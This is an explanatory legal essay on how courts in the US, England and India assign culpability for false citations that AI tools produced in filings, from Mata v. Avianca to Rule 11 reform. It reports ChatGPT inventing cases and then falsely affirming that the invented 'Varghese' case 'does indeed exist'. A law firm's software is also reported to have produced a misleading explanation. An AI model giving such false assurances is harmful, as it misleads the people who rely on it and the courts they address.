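# Deliberate, Reckless or Negligent: How Culpability Is Assigned for Falsehoods Made with AI

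## The mental states and the kinds of AI falsehood

Law and professional ethics classify people who make false statements by their state of mind, separating those who lied from those who ignored a risk they knew about and those who were careless. Chatbots and other artificial intelligence (AI) tools make this harder, because the person who presents a false statement often did not write it and may not have read it. An AI-mediated falsehood is a false statement of fact or law that an AI tool produced or helped to produce and that a person or organisation then presented to others. Courts have dealt with more of these falsehoods than anyone else, and the first prominent case came from New York.

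### Mata v. Avianca

According to Judge Castel's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Roberto Mata sued the airline, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight. Avianca answered that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he asked ChatGPT to argue the point and then to supply cases supporting it. ChatGPT supplied cases that did not exist. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing on March 1, 2023. LoDuca had reviewed it for style but had not read any of the cases.

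Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find several of them either, and in April it ordered LoDuca to produce copies. He asked for more time, falsely saying that he was on vacation, when it was Schwartz who was away. He then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, with excerpts of the invented decisions attached. One of these, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", starts as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Schwartz admitted on May 25 that the cases came from ChatGPT, but he still described it as a supplement to his research, when it had been the only source of his substantive arguments.

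Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, a mental state that US courts require for some sanctions. He ordered them and their firm to pay $5,000 jointly, and to write to their client and to every judge falsely named as the author of an invented opinion. He also remarked that the record would "look quite different" if they had owned up in March or April. Their later explanation of the falsehood was separate conduct from the falsehood itself, and it made their position much worse.

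Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, but for different reasons. For Schwartz, who had used ChatGPT, the finding rested on the April affidavit, because he had searched for "Varghese", failed to find it and not disclosed this. Castel wrote that sloppy research alone would have been merely unreasonable. LoDuca had not used ChatGPT and testified that it "never crossed my mind" that the cases were bogus. Castel still found bad faith in his March filing itself, because he had signed it without making any inquiry.

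That second finding is harder to reconcile with the idea that bad faith is a state of mind. One possible explanation is that a signature on a court paper vouches both that the contents are sound and that the signer has looked into them. LoDuca may well not have known that the contents were unsound, but he must have known that he had not looked into them.

### The mental states

The usual reference text for these distinctions is the *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute, a private body of lawyers, adopted in 1962. According to its foreword, it influenced, in some part, thirty-four state codes enacted by 1983. Most AI-mediated falsehoods never reach a criminal court, but judges in civil cases also use its vocabulary. Section 2.02 defines four kinds of culpability, and section 2.05 covers liability that requires none of them. The table applies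 each to one situation.

| Mental state | What the Code requires | A lawyer whose brief cites an invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose, or intention | A conscious aim to act in that way or cause that result | Asks a chatbot to invent a helpful case so as to fool the judge |
| Knowledge | Awareness of the fact, or practical certainty of the result | Looks the case up, learns that it does not exist, cites it anyway |
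| Recklessness | Conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Realises that the case may be an invention and files without checking |
| Negligence | Failure to perceive such a risk when the person should have | Never considers that the case may be fake, though a reasonable lawyer would have |
| Strict liability (the Code says "absolute") | Nothing about the person's mind | Answers for the fake case however careful the checking was |

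Intention and knowledge are nearly the same when applied to a statement's falsity. Falsity is a circumstance, not a result, and under the Code a person acts purposely toward a circumstance if he is aware of it, or believes or hopes that it exists. The remaining difference is whether the speaker wanted to deceive anyone. The term "deliberate falsehood" covers a statement made either with knowledge that it is false or in order to deceive.

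The mental states are also ranked, and proof of a higher one satisfies any rule that requires a lower one. Proof that a lawyer knew the case was fake therefore satisfies a rule that requires recklessness. Where a criminal statute names no mental state, the Code requires at least recklessness by default.

Negligence under the Code requires a "gross deviation" from reasonable care, whereas civil courts generally ask only whether someone failed to take the care that a reasonable person in that position would take. The Code also allows strict liability only where the penalty is no worse than a fine, while civil law uses it more freely. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a manufacturer who pays for injuries caused by a product that it never meant to be defective. The law firm in *Mata* was in a similar position. Castel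 made no finding about the firm's own state of mind, because the rule makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional.

### Subjective and objective tests

The tests for intention and knowledge are subjective, meaning they depend on what the person knew, believed or suspected. The test for negligence is objective and depends on what a reasonable person would have known or done. Recklessness is partly subjective and partly objective, because the person must actually have been aware of the risk, and ignoring it must depart grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave.

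Whether the test is subjective or objective can decide a case. Fraud depends on what the speaker believed, so someone who honestly believes a false statement does not commit fraud by making it, as Cooper and colleagues note. Under an objective test, the same honest belief may not help the speaker. It also does not help that other people do the same thing. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (Rane, 2024) distinguishes the reasonable person from the average person, who may occasionally text while driving when a reasonable person would not. By the same logic, a lawyer who pastes in unchecked citations cannot excuse it by showing that half the profession does so too.

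In *Mata*, the standard for sanctions depended on who initiated them. If Avianca had asked for sanctions, the lawyers would have had 21 days to withdraw the filing. If they didn't, the court could have sanctioned them because the filing was objectively unreasonable. But the court acted on its own initiative, which gave the lawyers no such grace period, and precedent in that circuit at the time required subjective bad faith.

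A judge applying a subjective test does not have to believe what people say they were thinking. Schwartz declared that until May he "could not fathom" ChatGPT inventing multiple cases. Castel disbelieved him because Schwartz had read Avianca's brief, understood that the court could not find the cases, and failed to find two of them himself.

### Wilful blindness

Wilful blindness, which Castel called "conscious avoidance", means suspecting the truth and taking care not to confirm it. Many courts treat it as equivalent to knowledge. The US Supreme Court gave the leading definition in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case (text on FindLaw). A company had copied a rival's deep fryer, choosing a model sold overseas that carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that a defendant must believe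 there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Knowing of a risk and being indifferent to it is not enough, and is closer to recklessness.

The *Model Penal Code* requires only the first half of the *Global-Tech* test. Under section 2.02(7), awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. This difference matters for AI output because the typical failure is an omission. A lawyer who strongly suspects that a citation is fake and never looks it up meets the Code's test. Whether he also meets the *Global-Tech* test depends on whether a court treats his failure to look as a deliberate action.

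Either version requires a high probability that the particular statement is false. Knowing only that chatbots sometimes invent things is weaker, and supports recklessness at most. Schwartz's mental state was more culpable because an opponent had listed the missing cases by name, and he had searched for one and failed to find it.

### Why language models produce false text

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Cooper and colleagues explain that training rewards output that looks similar to the training data. It does not involve checking citations against a register of real cases. A legal citation has a rigid form (two names, a volume, a reporter, a page, a year), so a model can produce a perfect-looking one whether or not the case exists. Asking the model to confirm a case does not reliably expose a fake. When Schwartz finally asked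 whether "Varghese" was real, ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist". Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, attributes the tendency to how AI programs are trained and structured, and does not foresee it ending. Many legal products now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which they search a database first and have the model write from the results. This helps, but the search can return the wrong document and the model can misread the right one. The wording of the question also affects accuracy. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, found high error rates on hand-drafted questions that contained a false assumption. Schwartz's first prompt told ChatGPT to argue for the conclusion he wanted.

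### Fabrications and inaccuracies

A hallucination is false output that an AI model presents as true. The Ninth Circuit's *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), an order disciplining two immigration lawyers, divides hallucinations into fabrications, which are cases, quotations, sources or facts that do not exist, and inaccuracies, which are real sources cited for claims they do not support. Some vendors count only fabrications. The court rejected that definition as irrational because a tool that answered every query with a link to *Brown v. Board of Education* would count as hallucination-free.

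Anyone with a free database can expose an invented case in a minute, although people do not always try. In *LNU*, the government's answering brief did not mention the two invented cases. An inaccurate citation to a real case is harder to catch because the name and page match, so only someone who reads the decision will notice the problem. One of the *LNU* briefs cited *Singh v. Gonzales*, a real decision about a late motion to reopen a case, as a ruling on translation errors and witness credibility. That error is obvious to anyone who opens the decision, but the Ninth Circuit concedes that others may be difficult to tell apart from poor legal reasoning.

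Elrod reports that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases. The brief in *Fletcher* contained sixteen fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, including a claim that an earlier decision had reversed a sanctions award when it had affirmed one. *Mata* had similar errors too, though the invented cases got the attention. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) calls the invented case the simplest failure, and argues that a claim with a real citation is reliable only if the authority supports it for the relevant jurisdiction, date and stage of the case.

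Software has trouble with the subtle errors as well. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI models look for them. Their best system, built on the 2025 model GPT-5 with access to search tools, reliably spotted nonexistent cases, but it caught 83.2% of misstated holdings and only 52.8% of wrong page references. It also raised many false alarms. Its overall scores imply that roughly six in ten of its warnings were mistaken, if both scores come from the same pool of citations.

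The difference between inventing a case and misdescribing a real one affects culpability. An invented case is good evidence that nobody looked it up, because there was no case to find. If the case is real but misdescribed, the person may have honestly misread it, or may dishonestly claim to have done so. One public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). That count presumably leans toward fabrications, since those are what people notice.

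### How often it happens

The best-known measurement, now outdated, is from 2024, when Magesh and colleagues put a set of legal queries to commercial legal research tools. The tools hallucinated in between 17% and 33% of answers, counting inaccuracies as hallucinations. In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit still knew of no more recent independent figures.

More recently, Das and colleagues tested eight research set-ups, pairing two search methods with four models, on European data protection law and a French-language civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support or contradicted. The models were already dated, and the test covered no commercial products. The error rate also depends heavily on whether claims or answers are counted. In the set-up with the lowest share of bad claims on data protection law, only 1.5% of claims were unsupported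 or contradicted, but its answers were long, and a fifth of them contained at least one such claim.

Liu and colleagues counted citations instead. They gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of ChatGPT and checked over 8,000 case citations. About 25% were fabricated in the earliest models, 1.23% in the best model of mid-2024, and 6.57% in GPT-5.1, from late 2025. These rates exclude inaccuracies, so they cannot be compared with the 17% and 33%.

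A judge asking whether a risk was "substantial" would probably find the rate per document more useful than the rate per citation. If errors were independent, which is probably not quite true, a brief with ten citations would have about a 12% chance of containing at least one fabrication at the lower rate and about a 49% chance at the GPT-5.1 rate. At the GPT-5.1 rate, a lawyer could therefore be fairly confident in any single citation and still have about an even chance of filing a brief that contains a fabrication.

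### A tool without a state of mind

As the law stands, ChatGPT cannot have any of the mental states above. The *Model Penal Code* defines a "person" to include human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations. Rane observes that it is hard even to say what intent would mean in terms of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Some theories would assign an AI system a constructive state of mind, but the courts in *Mata*, *Fletcher* and *LNU* focused on the lawyers. The Ninth Circuit said that the breach happens when someone signs and files, not during research and drafting, and that it generally does not matter whether the false citation came from a machine or the lawyer.

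In an ordinary lie, one person composes the sentence and knows that it is false. With an AI-mediated falsehood, the software composes the sentence, and any belief about it has to be found in whoever typed the prompt, whoever signed the result, the firm that employed them or the company that built the tool. These people may never have thought about that particular sentence. Schwartz had no opinion about "Varghese" before ChatGPT produced it, and LoDuca had none when he signed. But a court could examine how each of them had treated the chance that it was fake, and what each did once someone told them that it was.

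## Who is answerable for the statement

Before a court can ask what someone knew about a false statement, it has to decide whose statement it was. A client, a junior who typed the prompt, a colleague who edited the draft and the lawyer who signed may all have contributed to the same brief. Courts usually start with the person who submitted the document.

### Signing and filing

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to a US federal trial court, "whether by signing, filing, submitting, or later advocating it", certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry. Federal courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi assess that inquiry as of when the paper was signed, which they call the "snapshot" rule.

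None of this depends on how the draft was produced. In *LNU*, the Ninth Circuit treated signing and filing as the breach. The use of AI mattered only to the duty of candour, which requires lawyers not to mislead a court and to correct false statements already made, because the lawyers had denied using it.

### Clients who supply the research

Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. When the judge gave the defendants more time to file evidence, Al-Haroun applied to undo her order. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, each supported the application with a witness statement full of legal citations. According to *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), an English High Court judgment that dealt with this case and another together, a court assistant listed 45 of them. Eighteen of the cases did not exist, and many of the real ones did not contain the quoted words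 or had nothing to do with the subject. Al-Haroun had done the research himself with public AI tools, search engines and websites, and Hussain had relied on it without checking it.

Al-Haroun apologised and tried to take all the blame. The court accepted that he had not meant to mislead anyone, but called it extraordinary that his lawyer, Hussain, had relied on him for legal research. It referred Hussain to his regulator but did not start contempt proceedings, because it was satisfied that Hussain had not known the citations were fake. A deliberate deception "was always going to fail" because one of the invented decisions bore the name of the judge hearing the application.

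A barrister had also seen the material. He advised against the application but, according to Hussain's side, did not point out the fake citations. The court did not refer him to his regulator, partly because the advice was in dispute and partly because he "did not put the material before the court".

In India, a lawyer tried to blame the clients instead. The Supreme Court decided the case, *Deepak Raheja v. Omkara*, on October 15, 2026. It was an appeal over the insolvency of two hotel companies. The appellants' side had filed a compilation of judgments, and their opponents objected that it was full of AI-generated fakes. Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court laments lawyer blaming client for AI-generated fake judgments* that the judges criticised the advocate-on-record, the lawyer responsible for the filing, for shifting responsibility onto the clients while feigning ignorance of the compilation's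 contents. The judges still proposed to make the clients pay exemplary costs, and dropped the idea only when they learned that one client had died. Thyagarajan mentions no penalty for the advocate.

That is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), decided three months earlier, in which two other judges called it misconduct for an advocate to cite AI-generated precedents without verifying them. Perhaps the October judges saw costs as a matter between the parties and discipline as one for the Bar Council of India, which the July judges had told to draw up rules. *Raheja* is also a weak precedent on the facts, since the judges made no separate finding that any particular judgment was AI-generated.

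### Lawyers who rely on each other

The Northern District of Mississippi's *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026) arose from a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer and a city. Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the filings and a Mississippi lawyer, known as local counsel, who sponsored the outsider and co-signed. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find four authorities that the city cited or two that Withers cited.

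Both drafters admitted using AI and not checking what it produced. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, used a program called First Drafts. Kathryn Williams, for the city, used a research tool that, by her own first account, was not built to cover Mississippi law. Neither local counsel had reviewed the filings or known about the AI. One of them, Mark McClinton, did not know that his side's motions were being filed, because he had previously let Williams add his electronic signature to papers he had not read.

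Aycock found that all four had violated Rule 11, since a lawyer cannot delegate the duty to check to co-counsel. She removed them all from the case but did not treat them as equally culpable. She found that the drafters had acted in bad faith, barred them from appearing in the district for two years, and fined Wilson $2,500 and Williams $3,500. She found local counsel merely negligent and fined them $1,000 each. Aycock had already cancelled the clients' trial, and they now had 60 days to find new lawyers.

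In *Mata*, Castel had found bad faith when LoDuca did much the same as local counsel here. So a signature may establish that a lawyer is answerable but not how culpable the lawyer is.

### Officials and judges

A tax official's order takes effect without a judge having to accept its arguments, so a false citation in it can do harm immediately. In December 2025 an officer in Gujarat, India, cancelled the tax registration of a firm, Faiz Enterprise. He later refused to restore it, and the firm's appeal failed. The firm then argued in the Gujarat High Court that one of the cases he had cited did not exist and that two others did not support him, according to Taxo.online's *GST Cancellation Order Based on AI-Generated Non-Existent Case Laws Set Aside* (2026).

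LiveLaw reports in *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026) that the officer apologised in August 2026, explaining that he was on probation and inexperienced. The court cancelled everything from the original notice to the failed appeal and told the department to start again. It also ordered officials to follow new departmental instructions to check every AI-supplied authority against official primary sources. It warned that any violation would be contempt of court. LiveLaw mentions no personal penalty for the officer.

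The remedy here was to undo the decision, which does not require anyone to be at fault. The Supreme Court of India had taken the same approach in July, after an insolvency tribunal relied on six authorities that were invented or contained invented paragraphs, and an appeal tribunal repeated them. The bank in the case swore that its lawyers had not cited them and that the insolvency tribunal had found them through its own research. The Supreme Court held that a decision resting on such material is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the outcome. The parties had to start again, 22 months after the insolvency tribunal's order.

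The judges were less clear about personal fault. They called a judge's reliance on fake precedents a "serious lapse", although the Supreme Court of India, in an order earlier in 2026, had described a trial court's use of such precedents as misconduct.

### Supervisors and firm policies

The other case in the 2025 English judgment concerned a homeless man's claim against a London council. His barrister, who was still in training, had cited five cases that did not exist. A paralegal at the charity handling the claim asked her for copies several times and passed everything on to her own supervisor, a solicitor. He eventually approved a reply, drafted by the barrister, that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors". He changed only "me" and "I" to "we". The High Court found that the paralegal was not at fault in any way and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

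An earlier judge had criticised the paralegal because the reply had gone out under her name. 11KBW (2025), the chambers of the barrister who represented her, notes that the full facts came out only because the client waived the confidentiality of his lawyers' messages. If he had refused, the paralegal might still have been blamed, although she had behaved better than anyone else involved.

The court also said that heads of chambers, who lead groups of barristers, and managing partners of law firms must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone who provides legal services understands their duties when using AI. In future hearings of this kind, courts would ask whether these leaders had done so.

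A supervisor can be answerable without having signed anything. In *Hill v. Workday* (N.D. Cal. 2026), an associate at a small firm signed a brief that cited an invented case. The firm's owner, Lenden Webb, had not researched, drafted or read the brief, but his name was in the signature block. Magistrate Judge Peter Kang ordered him to pay $1,001 personally, take four hours of classes and circulate the order throughout his firm. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes the case as apparently rare because the penalty was mainly for poor supervision, but Kang cited an earlier Oklahoma case, *Mattox*, in which a court sanctioned three supervising lawyers.

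Webb's breach was separate from the associate's. California's professional rules require a law firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the firm has measures to keep its lawyers compliant. Direct supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the lawyers under them comply. A supervisor who makes no such effort breaks the rule even if they don't know what the junior lawyer did.

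An AI policy may help to show that a manager made an effort, but it does little for the person who signs the filing. The *LNU* lawyers said they had never suspected AI use because their firm banned it. The Ninth Circuit held that a signature is not conditional on which tools subordinates may have used, and called the ban irrelevant to whether the lawyers had honestly believed that the fake cases were typing errors. The ban also did not address the firm's lack of checking. Unlicensed law graduates wrote the firm's legal arguments, and by the lawyers' own account nobody normally checked the graduates' citations, so a case that a graduate had made up without any software would also have got through.

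A firm's policy can even count against a lawyer who ignores it. In *Withers*, Williams was a partner at a firm that required its lawyers to verify the software's output. Judge Aycock treated Williams's disregard of that policy as evidence of bad faith, as another federal judge had done in *Johnson v. Dunn*.

In 2025, England's solicitors' regulator authorised an AI-driven law firm called Garfield. According to the regulator's announcement, quoted by the Supreme Court of India, named solicitors are responsible for everything the firm's system produces, and the system cannot propose case law.

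### People without lawyers

Someone who appears without a lawyer bears the duty alone. Rule 11 applies expressly to an "unrepresented party", and English courts also treat what such people file as their own. But they can't reasonably be expected to know what a lawyer knows. Harber, an English taxpayer, cited nine invented tribunal decisions that she said had come from "a friend in a solicitor's office". She conceded that AI might have produced them, but could not see why it mattered. She then asked how the tribunal could be sure that the tax authority's cases were real, because she had not heard of the free websites for looking up cases.

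The High Court of Justice lists her case among several others with widely varying outcomes. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), two people relied on a summary of an invented judgment. The judge "narrowly and somewhat reluctantly" decided against a contempt summons because he doubted that any court could be sure they knew the judgment was fake. A Missouri court dismissed a litigant's whole appeal over a brief with multiple fake citations.

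Having a lawyer can protect clients from the consequences of their own research. Al-Haroun produced the false citations himself, but the judgment imposed nothing on him because the court was examining the lawyers' conduct. Without a solicitor, he would have been the only person answerable for the citations.

### Whether the signer should carry the blame

The rule is easy to apply, because a court can see who signed without finding out who used which tool. But it can put the blame on the last person in the chain when the error started much earlier. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 California case on the same English list, lawyers at K&L Gates failed to check research that had been sent to them, and invented citations ended up in a brief. After a warning, they refiled it with about half a dozen errors still in it, and lost much of the sympathy they might have received. In *LNU* the court disciplined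 the two lawyers but not the graduates who had written the arguments. The vendor of the tool Webb's firm used was not before the court. Webb said that a sales representative had told him there was "no way" the tool could hallucinate, although he had also read the vendor's disclaimer about accuracy.

The usual reply is that by signing, a lawyer promises that he has checked the filing, and LoDuca knew he had not. On this view, the signer answers for breaking his own promise, not for someone else's mistake. Judges also rely on that promise. The Supreme Court of India points out that they trust lawyers to cite real precedents and would struggle to verify every one.

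This is convincing for invented cases but less so for subtle errors, because courts describe the signer's promise in two ways. Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, while an advisory note to the Ninth Circuit's own rules says the signer of a filing "is responsible for the accuracy of its contents". A lawyer who reads every case carefully and still misses an AI tool's misreading of one has arguably met the Rule 11 standard but not the Ninth Circuit's. None of the lawyers sanctioned in these cases had checked that carefully, so the courts did not have to choose between the two standards.

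The reply also assumes that people sign documents themselves. McClinton's electronic signature went onto motions he did not know existed. His real mistake came earlier, when he let Williams sign papers for him that he had not read. He accepted that he should at least have read the motions when he received the court's automatic notice of filing.

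## Which mental state each rule requires

Once a court knows who is answerable for a false statement, it has to choose which rule to apply before it can classify the conduct, because the same filing can be negligent under one rule and blameless under another. Abid Hussain, an English solicitor, filed citations from his client without knowing they were fake. His lack of knowledge spared him contempt proceedings, but the High Court still referred him to his regulator, because a solicitor can break the professional rules without knowing that anything is false.

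The table covers the main rules in England, the United States and India. The entries on competence and candour use California's professional rules, which the Ninth Circuit applied in *LNU*.

| Rule | Mental state required | Maximum consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| England: wasted costs order | Negligence is enough | Paying the costs that the conduct wasted |
| England: barristers' ban on misleading a court | Knowledge or recklessness | Disbarment |
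| England: contempt of court | Knowledge that the material is false, or no honest belief that it is true | Two years in prison |
| England: perverting the course of justice | Intention to interfere with the administration of justice | Life in prison |
| US: Rule 11, on an opponent's motion | None; the test is whether the inquiry was reasonable | Whatever is enough to deter, including the opponent's legal fees |
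| US: Rule 11, on the judge's own initiative | Disputed, from unreasonableness up to bad faith | Whatever is enough to deter, without legal fees |
| US: section 1927, on dragging out a case | "Unreasonably and vexatiously"; courts disagree on whether this means bad faith | The extra costs and legal fees |
| US: a court's inherent power | Usually bad faith | No fixed limit; can include dismissing the case |
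| US: appellate Rule 46 | Depends on the duty breached | Disbarment from that court |
| California: competence and diligence | Intention, recklessness or gross negligence, unless the failure is repeated | Disbarment |
| California: candour | Actual knowledge, which a court may infer | Disbarment |
| India: citing AI-generated precedents without verification | None stated | For the Bar Council of India to decide |
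| India: a judgment that rests on invented precedents | None | Loss of the judgment |

### England

A wasted costs order makes a lawyer pay for expense that the lawyer's own conduct caused. Negligence is enough, but someone must have incurred unnecessary costs, and the order must be just in all the circumstances. A lawyer who carelessly included a fake citation would therefore owe nothing under this rule if it caused no unnecessary costs, even if it broke several professional rules.

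Barristers must not "knowingly or recklessly" mislead a court or anyone else. They also have a duty to work competently, which does not depend on what they knew. The Bar Council, their professional body, warns in its guidance that misleading a court inadvertently would still count as "incompetent and grossly negligent". As the High Court summarises it, the solicitors' rule against misleading a court covers omissions and mentions neither knowledge nor recklessness, although the court thought the two professions' positions materially similar. Incompetence alone breaks the rules of either profession, so the court considers referral to the regulator likely to be appropriate whenever a lawyer files false citations. The regulator must then decide whether the lawyer was reckless or merely incompetent.

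Contempt is harder to prove. The person must have intended the court to treat the material as genuine, and must have either known it was false or had no honest belief that it was true. The first requirement rarely matters for citations, since nearly everyone who cites a case wants the court to treat it as real. The second means that negligence is not enough. LoDuca, who said he never suspected that the cases cited in *Mata* were fake, would probably have escaped contempt in England if the court had believed him, though he would still have been an obvious candidate for a wasted costs order.

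The position is less clear for a lawyer who knows that a chatbot invents cases and files its citations unread. He does not know that any of them is false, but he may not honestly believe that they are all true. If so, contempt could reach some reckless lawyers. A footnote to the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) describes an English case, *Cork v Smith*, that points the other way. A junior associate at the law firm Pinsent Masons accepted a statutory quotation that the firm's internal AI program had invented, and the supervising partners missed it. When the judge questioned the quotation, the firm replied with a misleading explanation, also produced by the software. The judge decided against contempt proceedings because there was no deliberate dishonest intent. The Indian judges called the firm's oversight "reckless", though they may have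 been using the word loosely.

Even when the mental state is proved, the court may decide not to bring contempt proceedings. It first considers whether someone may have committed a contempt, then separately decides whether to pursue it. In *Ayinde*, the court found that the barrister may have committed a contempt but did not bring proceedings.

The most serious offence, perverting the course of justice, requires deliberately placing false material before a court with intent to interfere with the administration of justice. The High Court of Justice knew of one barrister jailed for this over a fake legal authority. He received 12 months for deliberately causing another person to put it before a court, and his profession's disciplinary body dealt with him in 2008, long before chatbots. The High Court expects referrals to the police to be extremely rare.

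### Rule 11 in the United States

Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, so honest belief alone is not enough. The test used to be different, and *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) traces how it changed.

The original rule of 1938 required lawyers to certify that they had "good ground" for a pleading. Courts read it as requiring subjective bad faith for a sanction, and for about forty years they rarely imposed one. In 1983 the US Supreme Court, which approves the federal rules, replaced that test with an objective one and made sanctions compulsory for any violation. Critics complained that the new version was harsh and discouraged lawyers from making novel arguments. In 1993 the Court kept the objective test but made sanctions optional and limited them to what is enough to deter the lawyer and others in a similar position. It also added the "safe harbour", a 21-day grace period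 for withdrawing a filing.

The 1993 version also sets out how judges can act without a motion, by ordering a lawyer to show why his conduct did not violate the rule. A lawyer who receives such an order has no safe harbour. The committee that drafted the amendment said judges would ordinarily issue these orders only in situations "akin to a contempt of court", a phrase US courts have argued about ever since.

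### When the judge acts unprompted

Each federal court of appeals sets precedent for the trial courts in its own region, or circuit. Rodriguez finds that most circuits apply the same objective test whether or not an opponent asked for sanctions. The Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits require conduct akin to contempt, which is worse than unreasonable conduct, but none of them has expressly required subjective bad faith. The Second Circuit, which includes New York, expressly required subjective bad faith in 2003.

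That decision, *In re Pennie & Edmonds*, arose from a trademark dispute over pasta sauce. The defendants said they had used their labels before the plaintiff began selling its product. Evidence emerged that strongly discredited this, but their lawyers still let one of them repeat it in a sworn statement. The trial judge sanctioned the lawyers on his own initiative, and a divided Second Circuit reversed the sanction.

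The majority relied partly on the committee's comparison with contempt and partly on the missing safe harbour. A lawyer can withdraw a doubtful paper after an opponent's motion but not after a judge's order. If an honest but unreasonable filing could bring sanctions with no chance to withdraw it, lawyers might hold back submissions they were entitled to make. Judge Underhill dissented. He argued that the rule's text does not require bad faith and that the committee's phrase was "predictive, not restrictive", meaning that it described when judges would probably act without limiting when they could. The drafters had abandoned subjective bad faith in 1983, and he saw nothing in the 1993 notes that restored it.

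The dispute matters more for falsehoods made with AI than it did in the pasta sauce case, because judges have usually started these proceedings themselves. The 1993 committee saw the judge's own order as a measure for unusually serious cases, but it has become the normal response to fake citations.

*United States v. Cohen* (2024) shows how much can depend on the standard. A motion filed in a New York federal court for Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, cited three invented cases. Cohen's lawyer, David Schwartz (not the Schwartz of *Mata*), had received the cases from Cohen but assumed that another of Cohen's lawyers, whose skill he respected, had found them. The judge believed Schwartz, found at most "extreme carelessness" and felt compelled by the Second Circuit's test to impose no sanction. Rodriguez contrasts this with *Nora v. M & A Transport* (2025), in which a federal court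 in Louisiana, where the circuit applies the objective test, sanctioned a lawyer under Rule 11, also for three fake cases. The facts were not identical, but extreme carelessness would have been more than enough for a violation there.

The split may also help explain why Judge Castel found that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing a filing he hadn't read, while Judge Aycock, in *Withers*, found local counsel merely negligent for much the same conduct. Aycock sat in Mississippi, in the same circuit as Louisiana, and could fine a negligent signer. Castel, in New York, could not sanction LoDuca for his March filing without finding bad faith. Requiring bad faith can let careless lawyers escape sanctions, as in *Cohen*, but it may also lead judges to describe carelessness as bad faith.

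### The proposal to drop the bad-faith test

Rodriguez proposes amending Rule 11 so that judges acting on their own initiative assess conduct under "the same objective standard of reasonableness" that applies to an opponent's motion. He thinks this would restore what the drafters of 1983 and 1993 intended. He worries that *Cohen* gives lawyers a defence of sincere ignorance, sometimes called "empty head, pure heart", which the 1993 committee meant to eliminate. More broadly, he argues that punishment deters best when it is certain, severe and swift, and that it is not certain if lawyers can escape it because they believed their own filings.

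The proposal would also remove the 21-day safe harbour for filings that cite non-existent authorities, although a judge could still consider a prompt withdrawal when choosing the sanction. Rodriguez argues that the safe harbour lets a lawyer cite fake law, withdraw it when caught and leave the opponent to pay for finding it. Under the proposal, judges could also order payment of the opponent's legal fees on their own initiative, which the present rule allows only on a motion.

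The best argument for keeping the bad-faith requirement is still the one from *Pennie*, that a lawyer with no chance to withdraw a filing needs some other protection. Rodriguez's amendments would remove both the chance to withdraw and the bad-faith requirement for a lawyer who negligently cites a fake case. That seems defensible, because the *Pennie* majority feared losing submissions that might have been legitimate, and an invented precedent is never legitimate.

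As drafted, however, the new standard would cover every judge-initiated sanction under Rule 11, not only those for fake cases. It would apply to sanctions for an aggressive reading of a real statute or, as in *Pennie*, for presenting a client's doubtful evidence, where the fear of silencing lawyers is much more reasonable. A narrower amendment could apply the objective test only to whether the cited authorities and quotations exist. Rodriguez draws a similar line for the safe harbour, but not consistently. His proposed text refers to "non-existent legal authorities", while his explanatory note adds "other false representations of law". Under the text, a lawyer who misdescribed a real case would keep the safe harbour.

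The deterrence argument also has a weakness, because most circuits already use the objective test and lawyers there still file fake citations. Rodriguez's own list of sanctions includes many from those circuits, so the bad-faith test cannot be the main reason sanctions have failed to deter. A lawyer who never considers that a citation might be fake is not weighing the risk of punishment. The amendment would make results more consistent between circuits, which is a good enough reason to want it, but it might not reduce fake citations by much.

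In May 2026 Patricia Barksdale, a federal magistrate judge in Florida, suggested a smaller change, which would add "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited" to the list of things a lawyer certifies under Rule 11. This would make the duty explicit. It would probably not make the lawyer responsible for every error, because the rule's opening words limit everything on the list to what the lawyer believes after a reasonable inquiry. It also would not settle which mental state a judge must find when acting on the judge's own initiative.

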